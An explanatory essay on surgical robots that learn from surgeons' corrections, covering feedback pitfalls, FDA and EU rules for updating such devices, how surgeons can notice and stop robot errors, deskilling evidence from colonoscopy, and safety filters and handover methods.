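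Counting only the actions that the surgeon was free to correct could compensate for missing feedback. Suppose the robot made 100 hard pulls and 100 gentle ones, and each counted pull scores −1 if she corrected it and +1 if she didn't. If she was free during 12 of the hard pulls and corrected ten of them, their average score is (2 − 10)/12, or about −0.67. If she was free during 75 of the gentle pulls and corrected 15, their average is (60 − 15)/75, or 0.6. However, it is hard to know when she was free. An eye tracker can record that she was looking elsewhere, but she may also look straight at a mistake and leave it uncorrected because she decides that a bleed matters more.

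*MILE* (2025) models how a person decides whether to step in, whereas the earlier methods it discusses learn from the person's silence without modelling the reasons for it. The model includes how satisfied the person is with the robot. For surgery, it would also have to include how busy the surgeon is, or it could treat her silence as satisfaction.

Having few labels is a milder problem. Cao and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons from 50 at a time to five, or collected them a quarter as often. The success rate fell below 60% with comparisons alone, but stayed at 85% or higher with a hand-written starting score. Software can detect that a skipped comparison has no label, but if it counts silence as approval, it records a label that may be false.

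### Updates during a working session

Bad feedback is more dangerous if the robot acts on it before anyone has checked it. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that learns within a single session of less than an hour. It starts with a policy trained on demonstrations, and an operator takes over when necessary. After each attempt, the operator confirms whether the robot completed the task. The system keeps only the successful attempts, and training continues in the background while the robot works. After every five successes, the system produces a new version of the policy, which the robot adopts before its next attempt. The policy never changes during an attempt.

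The software records whether the person or the robot made each movement, and trains on both. The group tested this on one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder. The robot achieved 80% of the task's milestones, compared with 65% without those records and 67.5% when it trained only on the person's movements from the session. The person made less than 4% of the movements in the successful attempts, so nearly all the new data came from the robot.

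Gu and colleagues also compared this system with one that collected data for the same length of time without changing its policy, then trained afterwards. In 20 attempts at each of four tasks, the robot that updated during the session succeeded once more on each of two towel tasks, twice more on packing a chain, and equally often on inserting the bit. Gu and colleagues describe the final performance as comparable. The main benefit of updating during the session was that improvements came sooner, which matters less in surgery if the robot could instead be retrained that evening.

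They don't describe testing a new version before the robot uses it. Suppose that a surgical robot updated itself between stitches, and one update raised the chance of a faulty stitch from 1% to 10%. There would still be a 59% chance that its next five stitches had no faults, in which case the surgeon would have no reason to suspect a problem. She might also miss a fault when one occurred, since a stitch that is slightly too shallow can look fine until the patient coughs. If she confirmed that stitch as a success, it would become training data for the next update.

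The update schedule could also keep a bad version in use for longer. A new version arrives only after five successes, so a version that succeeds half the time would last ten attempts on average, and one that succeeds a fifth of the time would last 25. An operator could prevent this by rescuing failed attempts or restoring an earlier version. But a rescued attempt counts as a success, so no one could tell from the record of successes alone that the policy had become worse.

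The Málaga camera robot also updated during use, but it could only change the balance between two sensible behaviours. The two-armed robot retrains most of a policy with three billion parameters, so an update could affect movements that nobody corrected. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the robot retained its skills long term.

### Practice that a patient cannot provide

Several of these remedies can use recordings made during ordinary operations. Many surgeons can vote on the same clip, and the operating surgeon can grade her own delays after the patient has left. Early correction also requires little practice. Jiang and colleagues used only five runs per condition in their experiments, but they needed 25 further attempts at each task to test whether retraining had helped. Retraining with mixed corrections sometimes produced a robot that almost always failed, so those attempts would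 have to take place on a phantom.

Other remedies need far more repetition. Zhu and colleagues used between 800 and about 2,200 takeovers for each type of road. A surgeon who took over twice per operation would need 400 to 1,100 operations to supply as many. They also let the car drive unsupervised and learn from its crashes. Without those drives, its failure rate on the highway was 50% instead of 34%.

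The arm in *TREND* needed few demonstrations, but it learned partly by trial and error, which is unsafe in a patient. The robot that updated between attempts successfully inserted screwdriver bits 41 times in one session, but a robot could not repeat an operation such as removing an appendix on the same patient. Stitching offers more repetition, but the robot's practice stitches would stay in the patient.

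To learn what a surgeon's silence means, researchers would have to make the robot move badly on purpose while she was busy and count how often she did not correct it. They could do this only on a phantom or in a simulator.

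## What may change in a robot already on the market

A company that sells surgical robots can't retrain them as freely as the researchers in those experiments could. A regulator has cleared a particular version, and an update that changes the robot's behaviour may need a new review.

The French company Moon Surgical has agreed in advance with the FDA on some future changes to its robot, Maestro. Maestro has two motorised arms that hold a laparoscope (the camera used in keyhole surgery) and other instruments. The surgeon moves an instrument by its handle, and when she lets go, the arm keeps it in place. A function called ScoPilot can also move the camera. Its software detects known types of instrument in the picture, and the camera follows the one the surgeon has chosen when she gives the command.

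### Two changes to Maestro

On 27 June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Maestro (K250984) along with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. Under the plan, Moon may retrain the instrument detector on new data to recognise the existing types of instrument more accurately and in more brands. Moon may also add one new type, the cautery hook, which cuts and seals tissue with an electric current.

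A retrained detector must pass the same tests used for the instrument types already cleared, with equivalent performance requirements. Moon tested the cleared version on separate videos that included instrument brands absent from its training data. Moon measured precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of visible instruments detected). The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each had to meet Moon's requirement.

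Using the lower end of the confidence interval stops a company from passing because of a few lucky results. Suppose the requirement were 90% (Moon's real figure is not public). A detector that found 93 out of 100 instruments would fail because its interval starts at about 86%, while one that found 930 out of 1,000 would pass because its interval starts at about 91%.

Moon has to tell users about an update through a release note and a new user manual. A Moon employee installs the new software, so a hospital's camera should not start following cautery hooks without the hospital knowing.

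Maestro does not learn from the surgeon in the operating room. If she pulls the camera back every time ScoPilot brings it too close, the camera will come just as close in the next operation. The two changes in the plan improve the robot's recognition of instruments but would not teach it which view she prefers, which the experimental camera robots in Heidelberg and Málaga were meant to learn.

The new version can send data to Moon wirelessly, but only event logs and telemetry (measurements from the running machine). Retraining the detector requires pictures of instruments, which Moon would have to collect some other way.

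### What goes into a plan

In the United States, a company normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company can skip the new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and the device remains safe and effective.

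The FDA's advice on writing these plans is not binding. The FDA issued the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The December 2024 edition set out three parts for a plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three in the August edition.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. In the December edition, the FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, "detect cautery hooks" is specific enough, but "improve the camera work" would be too vague.

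The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and install the update. The company must keep its test data away from the people and software developing the update, or the robot might do well only because the test cases were used in development. The protocol also sets in advance the results an update must achieve. If an update fails, the company records the failure and does not install the update, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

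The company has to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a test allowed each version to detect instruments one percentage point less often than the last, the detection rate could fall by ten points over ten updates. If the software drives hardware, the company also has to check how the update affects the hardware. For example, a better instrument detector might make the camera arm move more often.

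In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. For example, retraining a detector and adding a new instrument type might each be safe alone, but the new type might make the software more likely to confuse two older types.

If a company departs from its plan when it changes a robot, the FDA generally considers the resulting device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. The agency can seize the device or seek a court order.

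The rules around these plans are still changing. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the FDA's quality-system requirements have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. A company has to carry out every change in its plan under that quality system. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general, not only those that use AI.

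### Automatic updates and personal versions

The FDA does not require every learning device to use a locked model. Its December edition covers automatic software updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. Updates may come once a year or less often, or continuously as the device takes in new data during use. Brown and Szewczyk confirm that automatic updates remain possible under the August edition.

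However, the FDA promises only to "consider" such plans and notes that automatic updates add complexity. It suggests that companies set clear boundaries on what the software may change by itself and discuss the plan with the agency before submitting it.

Devices of the same model may also come to differ. A plan can apply the same update to every device, or it can allow local versions if the company explains which local conditions justify them. The FDA mentions versions for a patient, provider, care unit or hospital. A provider can be an individual surgeon, so these rules could conceivably allow a robot that adapts to one surgeon.

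One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission because the plan covered this change and the manufacturer followed the plan. But a healthcare worker enters the recommended settings into the ventilator, while a camera robot would act on its new setting directly. None of the FDA's six examples involves a surgical robot or a device that retrains itself.

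### An invented robot that learns how close to come

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera robot that adjusts its starting distance from the tissue after each operation. It starts at 90 millimetres. If the surgeon's corrections average more than 5 millimetres in one direction, the robot starts the next operation 5 millimetres closer or further away.

The company could limit the distance to between 60 and 120 millimetres. This leaves only 13 settings, and engineers could test all of them on phantoms and ex vivo tissue before the robot went on sale. Every later update would then use a setting that had already passed. The engineers would need to repeat the tests for each surgical step, since a distance that suits a long dissection might bring the camera too close to an instrument during suturing. With eight steps, that makes 104 combinations, which is manageable.

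This approach would not work for a robot that retrained a large neural network every night, because nobody could test all the results beforehand. The company would have to test each new version automatically. If the robot updated itself 300 times a year, one update in ten made it worse, and the tests caught 95% of the bad ones, one or two bad updates would still get through each year on every robot. Reusing the same test data would add to the problem, since an update could pass just because it happened to suit those cases. The FDA asks companies how they would prevent this.

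Even the simple robot needs a rule about how much evidence justifies a change. A surgeon who is happy with the current distance might still make 12 corrections per operation for passing reasons, such as smoke. If these vary with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, their average will exceed 5 millimetres in either direction in about one operation in 12, and the robot will change the distance unnecessarily. Averaging over four operations would reduce this to less than one time in 1,000, provided the corrections are independent. They may not be, since one unusual patient could cause a dozen similar corrections. The plan should therefore require evidence from several operations, even though the company originally wanted an update after each one.

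The robot would also have to identify who was operating. If two surgeons shared it and it loaded the wrong profile, an update that was valid for one surgeon could make the robot behave unexpectedly for the other. The company should test the robot with the wrong profile loaded and with a surgeon who has no profile.

For each update, the company would need to record the corrections used, the old and new distances, the test results and the software version. The FDA also asks how a company will track harmful events for different updates and when it will restore an earlier version. The plan could, for instance, require the company to restore the 90-millimetre distance if the surgeon made twice as many corrections as usual in the next operation.

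Labels are harder to manage. The available labelling should match the version in use, including any site-specific changes. A new version or model of a device also needs a new identifying code. If every 5-millimetre change counted as a new version, a robot could need dozens of codes in a year, so the company should agree with the FDA beforehand on what counts as a version. Before the operation, the surgeon mainly needs a message giving the new distance and the reason for it, and a button to refuse the change. If she has to approve the change, the update is no longer fully automatic.

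### When the company would have to ask again

The table applies the FDA's principles to the invented robot. The agency would decide real cases on their details.

| What happens | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The distance changes from 90 to 85 mm, as the plan allows | No new submission, but the company records the change |
| The company wants to allow 40 mm | New submission, because this is outside the plan's limits |
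| An expert's ratings replace the surgeon's corrections as the measure of a good distance | New submission, because the method differs from the plan |
| The robot starts to predict where the surgeon will work next | New submission, because this is a new function |
| A hospital buys a different endoscope | No new submission if the plan covers that type and it passes the tests |
| The company wants to change the plan itself | Usually a new submission |

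The row about expert ratings is based on another version of the ventilator example, in which the manufacturer retrained its software for a purpose the plan allowed but had to use a different standard for deciding which answers were right. The FDA would require a new submission, even though the intended improvement was the same. For a robot that learns from people, changing whose judgement counts as correct can therefore matter as much as changing the software.

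The row about endoscopes resembles an example in which software that examines skin lesions can run on new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. A heat-sensing camera would require a new submission because the plan did not mention one. Testing matters for endoscopes because the Seoul robot's phase predictor failed with a new one.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use. Maestro's intended use is to hold and position laparoscopes and instruments, so its PCCP could not cover retraining it to cut.

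### The European rules in December 2026

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices that need an outside check. Under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or the range of devices covered. If the notified body has certified a device's technical file individually, the manufacturer needs that body's approval before making any change that could affect the device's safety or performance. The regulation contains no general equivalent of the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

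The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would revise the rules for changing a device already on the market. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a company can make without notice, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the company and the notified body would agree on a change control plan. RAPS reports that the Commission intends these plans to cover software, including AI. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects a delay before the new rules help companies, because notified bodies would have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

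The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs certification by a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software intended only for convenience or user assistance does not have a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health. That covers a camera that follows an instrument, since it could drive into the liver, although a company might argue that the camera only assists the user.

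Three of the Act's articles matter most for a robot that learns from its surgeon:

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, override it and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Whether a busy surgeon can do all this is a practical question that a design document can't settle.
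- **Article 15** deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. A camera robot might come too close while the surgeon is busy, count her silence as approval and come closer still next time.
- **Article 43** requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the company planned it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a PCCP.

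None of these requirements binds surgical robots yet. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but the European Union has postponed them to 2 August 2028. Article 43 is outside the postponed sections of the Act, but it has no effect on these robots until the rules that class them as high-risk apply. Companies and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

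The Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026. But by 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15 but not Article 43.

The Act's transition rules could discourage companies from making useful updates to older robots. If a company sold at least one robot of a given model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The whole robot then comes under the Act. Article 43's exception for changes planned at the time of a robot's assessment under the Act might not help, because an older robot never had that assessment.

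### Do the rules prevent useful learning?

Critics of locked models argue that locking a device preserves its mistakes. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the US market were locked, and that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) were meant to solve this problem. The plans have had little effect so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use a plan between 2023 and 2025. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance.

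Low use does not prove that the rules are too strict. Some companies may find the plans too expensive to prepare, but others may have no changes in mind that would need one. A company also can't write a plan until it can say what its device should learn.

The critics have a better argument about problems nobody predicted. A PCCP works when a company knows in advance what it will want to change, as Moon did with cautery hooks. If a new endoscope unexpectedly made a robot's software unreliable, engineers might fix it in a week by retraining on local images. Unless the plan covered that fix, they would probably have to prepare a new submission and wait for a decision, while hospitals either stopped using the function or kept using it despite the fault.

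A quick fix can itself be dangerous. Mixing early and late corrections caused one method of retraining a robot arm to fail, and in Seoul the policy that best matched the recordings was also the most dangerous. Both updates could have looked sensible to the engineers who made them, and only separate tests exposed the problems.

The two-armed robot's results suggest that a surgeon loses little if her robot waits until the evening to learn. She loses more if it must wait several months for a regulator, which is the critics' strongest point. The FDA partly addresses this by accepting that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The company with the unreliable endoscope could have planned for retraining on any new endoscope if it had been willing to test several very different ones before the robot went on sale.

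## How a surgeon can supervise a robot whose behaviour changes

Regulators can require that a surgeon be able to override a robot, but whether she does so in time depends on what else she is doing. The table lists the main systems described so far and shows who teaches each robot and who can stop it.

| System | Who supplies what it learns from | When the software changes | What the robot moves | Who can stop it |
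|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg camera robot | A second expert, by rating the view | Between series of operations | Camera | The surgeon, on a touch display or by pushing the arm |
| Málaga camera robot | The user, by ratings and corrections | After each stage of a task | Camera | The user, by correcting the camera |
| Stuttgart EEG study | Observers, through brain signals | Never, as the study trained no robot | A rod, in recorded clips | Nobody |
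| Purdue suction arm | Students, through EEG and eye tracking | Before use | Suction tool | The user, by steering the tool herself |
| Simulated eye-surgery robot | An expert, by demonstration | Before use | A virtual knife | Nobody |
| SRT-H | Demonstrators, and people who speak corrections | Between training sessions | Grasper, clip applier and scissors | A supervisor, by voice or touchscreen |
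| Harvard suture assistant | A person steering a second arm | Before use | A gripper that pulls the thread | The surgeon, by moving the arm by hand |
| Seoul appendectomy robot | Surgeons using hand-held instruments | Before use | Two instruments, one carrying an electric current | The surgeon, from a console |
| Maestro | Moon Surgical's engineers, with new pictures | When Moon installs a tested update | Camera | The surgeon beside the robot |

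Málaga was the only place where one person did the task, taught the robot and corrected it while the software kept changing. In Heidelberg, somebody other than the surgeon did the teaching. The group there hopes to have the robot learn from the surgeon's own corrections, which would make her operator, teacher and safeguard at once.

One lapse of attention could harm the surgeon's work as operator, supervisor and teacher. If the camera drifts too close while she is clamping a bleeding vessel, she works with a worse view and neither stops the camera nor corrects it. The software may treat the lack of correction as approval.

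Having a second person review the recording would give some protection. If the surgeon misses one mistake in ten and the reviewer independently misses one in ten, they both miss only one in 100. If the surgeon's reactions are the only record of what went wrong, one mistake in ten enters the training data as an example of good work.

### Noticing a mistake and stopping it

A surgeon can stop a robot's mistake only if they notice what the robot is doing, recognise it as a mistake, and have the time and means to intervene.

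Some mistakes are hard to see. In *AGRO-SUVIDE*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a da Vinci research robot on a model of debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound. The robot lifted pieces of foam out of a sticky gel, cut the strands that still held them and carried them to a tray. Monitoring software checked each step before the next one began. Most of the remaining failures were incomplete cuts that left a thin, transparent film. The software did not detect the film, so the robot carried the piece away while it was still attached.

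Other mistakes happen in full view but look like normal work until late. A clip applier heading for the wrong tube may follow almost the same path as one heading for the right tube beside it. Even a surgeon who recognises the problem needs a free hand, or a pedal or voice command that works, to intervene.

The time available is easier to calculate. While the surgeon responds, an instrument travels a distance of

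speed × (time to notice + time to act + time for the robot to stop).

Suppose a blade is 10 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it. The figures in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the delays add up. The surgeon takes 0.5 seconds to notice the danger, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to stop. Pressing a pedal takes 0.2 seconds if the surgeon's foot is already on it, while letting go of an instrument to reach a control takes 0.9 seconds.

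| Situation | Total time | Distance at 10 mm/s | Distance at 2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the blade, foot on the pedal | 0.8 s | 8 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Watching the blade, has to let go of an instrument | 1.5 s | 15 mm | 3 mm |
| Looks elsewhere for 2 s, foot on the pedal | 2.8 s | 28 mm | 5.6 mm |

At 10 millimetres a second, only the surgeon who is watching with her foot on the pedal saves the artery, with 2 millimetres to spare. At 2 millimetres a second, all three surgeons save it. However, a 60-millimetre movement then takes 30 seconds instead of six, and a surgeon who has to wait that long many times in an operation may look away more often.

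The example also assumes that the movement looks wrong from the start. If it looks right until the blade is 4 millimetres from the artery, a blade moving at 10 millimetres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds, too soon for anyone listed in the table to stop it. Faster reactions would not help much. The robot would have to slow down near the artery or show its intended path before it moves.

### What happens when people step in

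Many studies of surgical assistants report little about the people using them. Colan and colleagues read 96 articles in full for their review and excluded 41 of them for not reporting human factors, such as the surgeon's workload or performance.

The debridement experiment gives some evidence that a person can rescue the robot when it fails. The robot cleared three fragments in a row in 12 of 20 batches. When a person was allowed one action per batch, such as cutting a strand that the robot had missed, 19 batches were cleared. The robot failed on nine fragments spread over eight batches, so one batch must have had two failures. The person therefore rescued all seven batches that had only one.

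Every rescue worked, but the conditions were easy. The person had no operation to perform, the gel did not bleed, and the robot resumed only after the repair. Jin and colleagues do not report how long each rescue took.

People also helped the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches bowel. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, the robot's stitches in pigs and in tissue outside the body were more consistent and more resistant to leaks than those of experienced surgeons. Researchers intervened in about 40% of its trials, for example by holding the thread. They regard this as a realistic way for a surgeon and a robot to share the work. If so, a hospital using such a robot would need somebody in the room who is free to help for much of the operation.

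### Does relying on a machine make doctors worse?

A surgeon who has worked with a robot for months may be less ready to take over than a researcher watching a 20-minute experiment. The best-known evidence from a field close to surgery comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In trials, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen helps doctors find more adenomas, but doctors who get used to it might look less carefully when it is off.

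*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the software, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

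The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. However, doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that changes over time, the mix of patients or the season could explain the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

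| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the beginning, although three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a modest loss but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish study's own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps this one, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

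The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without help, while the Norwegian doctors ended with a long stretch without it. Perhaps a doctor who had help yesterday searches less carefully today, and recovers once she knows the help is gone. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish study did alone.

A surgical robot could have a larger effect than either study found, because the colonoscopy software only marks spots on a screen while the doctor still steers the camera and removes the growths. If a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot does the clipping and cutting in 95 of them, she practises those steps five times a year. Those five cases will probably include the patients whose anatomy the robot could not handle.

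### What an update does to her expectations

Surgeons learn how a robot tends to behave, and this affects when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a navigating robot in four scenarios. Novices intervened at significantly different times from both more experienced groups. They waited for clear signs of a problem, such as a robot stuck near a wall. People familiar with the robot's behaviour gave it more time to correct a problem by itself.

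Waiting is sensible if the robot usually recovers. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, and a supervisor who interrupted every time would be a nuisance. But a supervisor's patience depends on experience with one version of the software. If an update makes the robot pause less often, and mostly when it can't recover on its own, she needs to take over at pauses that look the same as the ones she used to wait through.

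An update that reduces the robot's mistakes can still make the operation more dangerous if the surgeon can no longer predict where they will occur. Suppose the old version places 50 faulty stitches in every 1,000, nearly all at the corners of the wound. The surgeon knows this, watches the corners closely and catches 90% of the faults, so five remain. The new version places only 20 faulty stitches in every 1,000, but they can occur anywhere. She catches half of them, so ten remain, twice as many as before.

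To prevent this, the surgeon needs to know where the new version behaves differently, and a release note that lists "improved stitching" is not enough. A company could run both versions on the same recorded operations, show her the 20 moments at which they disagreed most, and let her practise with the new one on a phantom. That might take an hour, which is reasonable if updates come twice a year but impossible if they come every night. A surgeon who works at two hospitals might also use two versions in the same week.

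### Restrictions during the operation

The simplest safeguard is not to update the robot during an operation. The experiment with the two-armed robot suggested that this rule has little downside. The surgeon does have to keep repeating a correction that a learning robot would have picked up, but a button that changes the camera distance for the rest of the operation would solve that without retraining. The rule does not protect against a bad update installed the evening before.

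Engineers can also put limits on movement in ordinary software that learning cannot alter. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, drew an egg-shaped region around a wound in a simulator, to stop the robot from pulling the needle out violently and tearing the tissue. With *x*, *y* and *z* as the needle tip's distances from the centre, and *a*, *b* and *c* as the region's half-lengths in the three directions, they defined

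*h* = 1 − (*x*²/*a*² + *y*²/*b*² + *z*²/*c*²).

At the centre *h* is 1, at the surface it is 0, and outside it is negative. A filter checks each movement the policy proposes and lets *h* fall no faster than in proportion to *h*. The tip can move freely near the centre, but it has to slow down as it approaches the surface and cannot cross it. The filter works whatever the policy has learned, provided the robot follows the filtered speed accurately. It can also stay on while the surgeon steers.

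The simulator could not run the filter live, so the researchers applied it to a recorded movement afterwards. The filter kept the tip inside the region.

A limit of this kind keeps the needle within a region, but the robot can still stitch the wrong layer there. The limit also has to be in the right place. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* notes that keeping tools away from critical anatomy depends on accurate registration, which means matching the robot's map to the patient's body. If the software keeps a blade 3 millimetres from an artery but the map is off by 4 millimetres, the blade can reach the artery. This is a greater problem in soft tissue, which moves, than in bone.

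Force limits involve a similar compromise. A limit low enough to protect healthy bowel may stop the robot from pulling a needle through scar tissue, and then the surgeon has to finish the stitch.

### Handing over when confidence is low

Watching a robot continuously is tiring, so several groups have tried to use software to determine when a person should take over. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) describes an early attempt. STAR cut along a marked pattern on pig fat with an electric cutting tool while blood hid part of the pattern. The researchers first measured how accurately the robot and a human operator each followed the pattern. They used these measurements to model how much confidence each deserved, and wrote a rule that divided control between them accordingly.

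*Tag-team Robot Surgery* (Carroll, 2019) shows why a surgeon and a robot might share control. The robot cut lines and circles more steadily than a person, but it could not work out where to cut when blood covered the tissue, whereas a surgeon could rely on judgement and experience. Compared with purely manual control, sharing control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44%. The accuracy gain was small, and most of the benefit was in reducing the operator's work.

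STAR's rule dealt with a difficulty the researchers had chosen in advance, but a learning robot will also meet problems that nobody listed. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* describes a more general method. The researchers trained five copies of a network from different random starting points, and the robot followed the average of their outputs. They found that the change in disagreement between the copies at the first step separated successes from failures, while the amount of disagreement hardly did. If disagreement did not fall enough, the robot requested help and a person steered it for the rest of the task.

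In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times by itself. A threshold based on position caught 19 of those failures and produced four unnecessary requests. Adding a second threshold, based on rotation, raised the failures caught to 20 and the unnecessary requests to nine.

Which setting is better depends on what an unnecessary request costs. The researchers count a false alarm as dangerous too, because it can distract a surgeon from something more important. If *q* is the chance that an unnecessary request causes a failure elsewhere, the quantity to minimise is

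missed failures + *q* × unnecessary requests.

For these trials that gives 2 + 4*q* for the first setting and 1 + 9*q* for the more cautious one, so the cautious setting is better as long as *q* is below one in five. But a robot that failed in half its tasks would never reach a hospital. If it failed in 50 of every 1,000 tasks and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the two totals would be about 4.8 + 200*q* and 2.4 + 450*q*. The cautious setting would then be better only if fewer than about one unnecessary request in 100 did harm. As the robot improves, the best threshold becomes less cautious, so someone has to reset it after each update.

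The requests in this experiment came at the start of a task, when taking over is easiest. Empleo and colleagues also measured disagreement between copies of a policy, but in simulated suturing where a warning could come at any time. When the needle fell out of the gripper at step 8, the software gave no warning until step 30, probably because the needle was mostly hidden anyway. Moving the camera to an unfamiliar angle set off the warning throughout. The researchers displayed the warnings but let the robot carry on, so their experiment did not show whether anybody could have taken over successfully.

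Disagreement between copies also can't reveal bad habits learned from the surgeon's feedback. All the copies learn from the same feedback, so they will agree on the habit and the software will report high confidence.

### Checks between operations

Engineers can test an update in a simulator before it reaches a patient. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes how Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist, does this with a digital copy of an operating room. A humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects after a procedure. The researchers varied the task in software, selected one version of the robot's program, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. The same order of tests would suit a surgical update, although tidying a room is far from surgery.

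Simulation is fast enough to look for rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 runs. At ten minutes each, these would take 500 hours on a phantom for every update, while a set of computers could simulate them overnight. However, if the simulator leaves out smoke, the runs won't reveal faults that smoke causes. Every update should therefore still go through the physical test, which is meant to expose what the simulator left out.

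A hospital could also require a second surgeon to approve each update. She can judge things that no test measures, such as whether a new camera angle would make a dissection awkward. Reviewing updates takes an expert's time, and her attention will fade if she approves 50 harmless ones in a row. It would help to show her the moments when the old and new versions differ most, and to occasionally include a known bad update to see whether she rejects it. She should preferably come from another department, so she is less likely to share the first surgeon's habits.

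Logs allow a hospital to find out what happened and return to the previous version. But the most important events are rare, so changes in their rate are hard to detect. If an update raised a complication rate from 1% to 2%, a hospital doing 200 operations a year would expect four complications instead of two, but it would see four or more about one year in seven even with the old version. Takeovers are more frequent and reveal a change sooner. If they rose from ten to 13 per operation, 20 operations would produce about 260 instead of 200, well beyond ordinary variation. A fall in takeovers is harder to interpret, because the surgeon may have stopped watching.

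The surgeon has to readjust when the robot returns to the old version. The engineers also have to remove the bad feedback from the training data, or the robot will learn the same habit again in the next update.

### Who answers for a learned habit

Suppose a camera robot has learned from one surgeon to work 20 millimetres closer to the tissue. A colleague uses it the next day, and the camera knocks a clip off an artery.

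One view is that the operating surgeon answers for the robot, as she would for a human assistant. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* describes surgeons as keeping the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover, and people with authority usually carry responsibility. Holding her responsible gives her a strong reason to watch the robot, but it is unfair if she did not know that the robot had changed or had less than half a second to react. The surgeon who taught the robot the habit is not clearly to blame either, since the habit may have worked well in her own operations.

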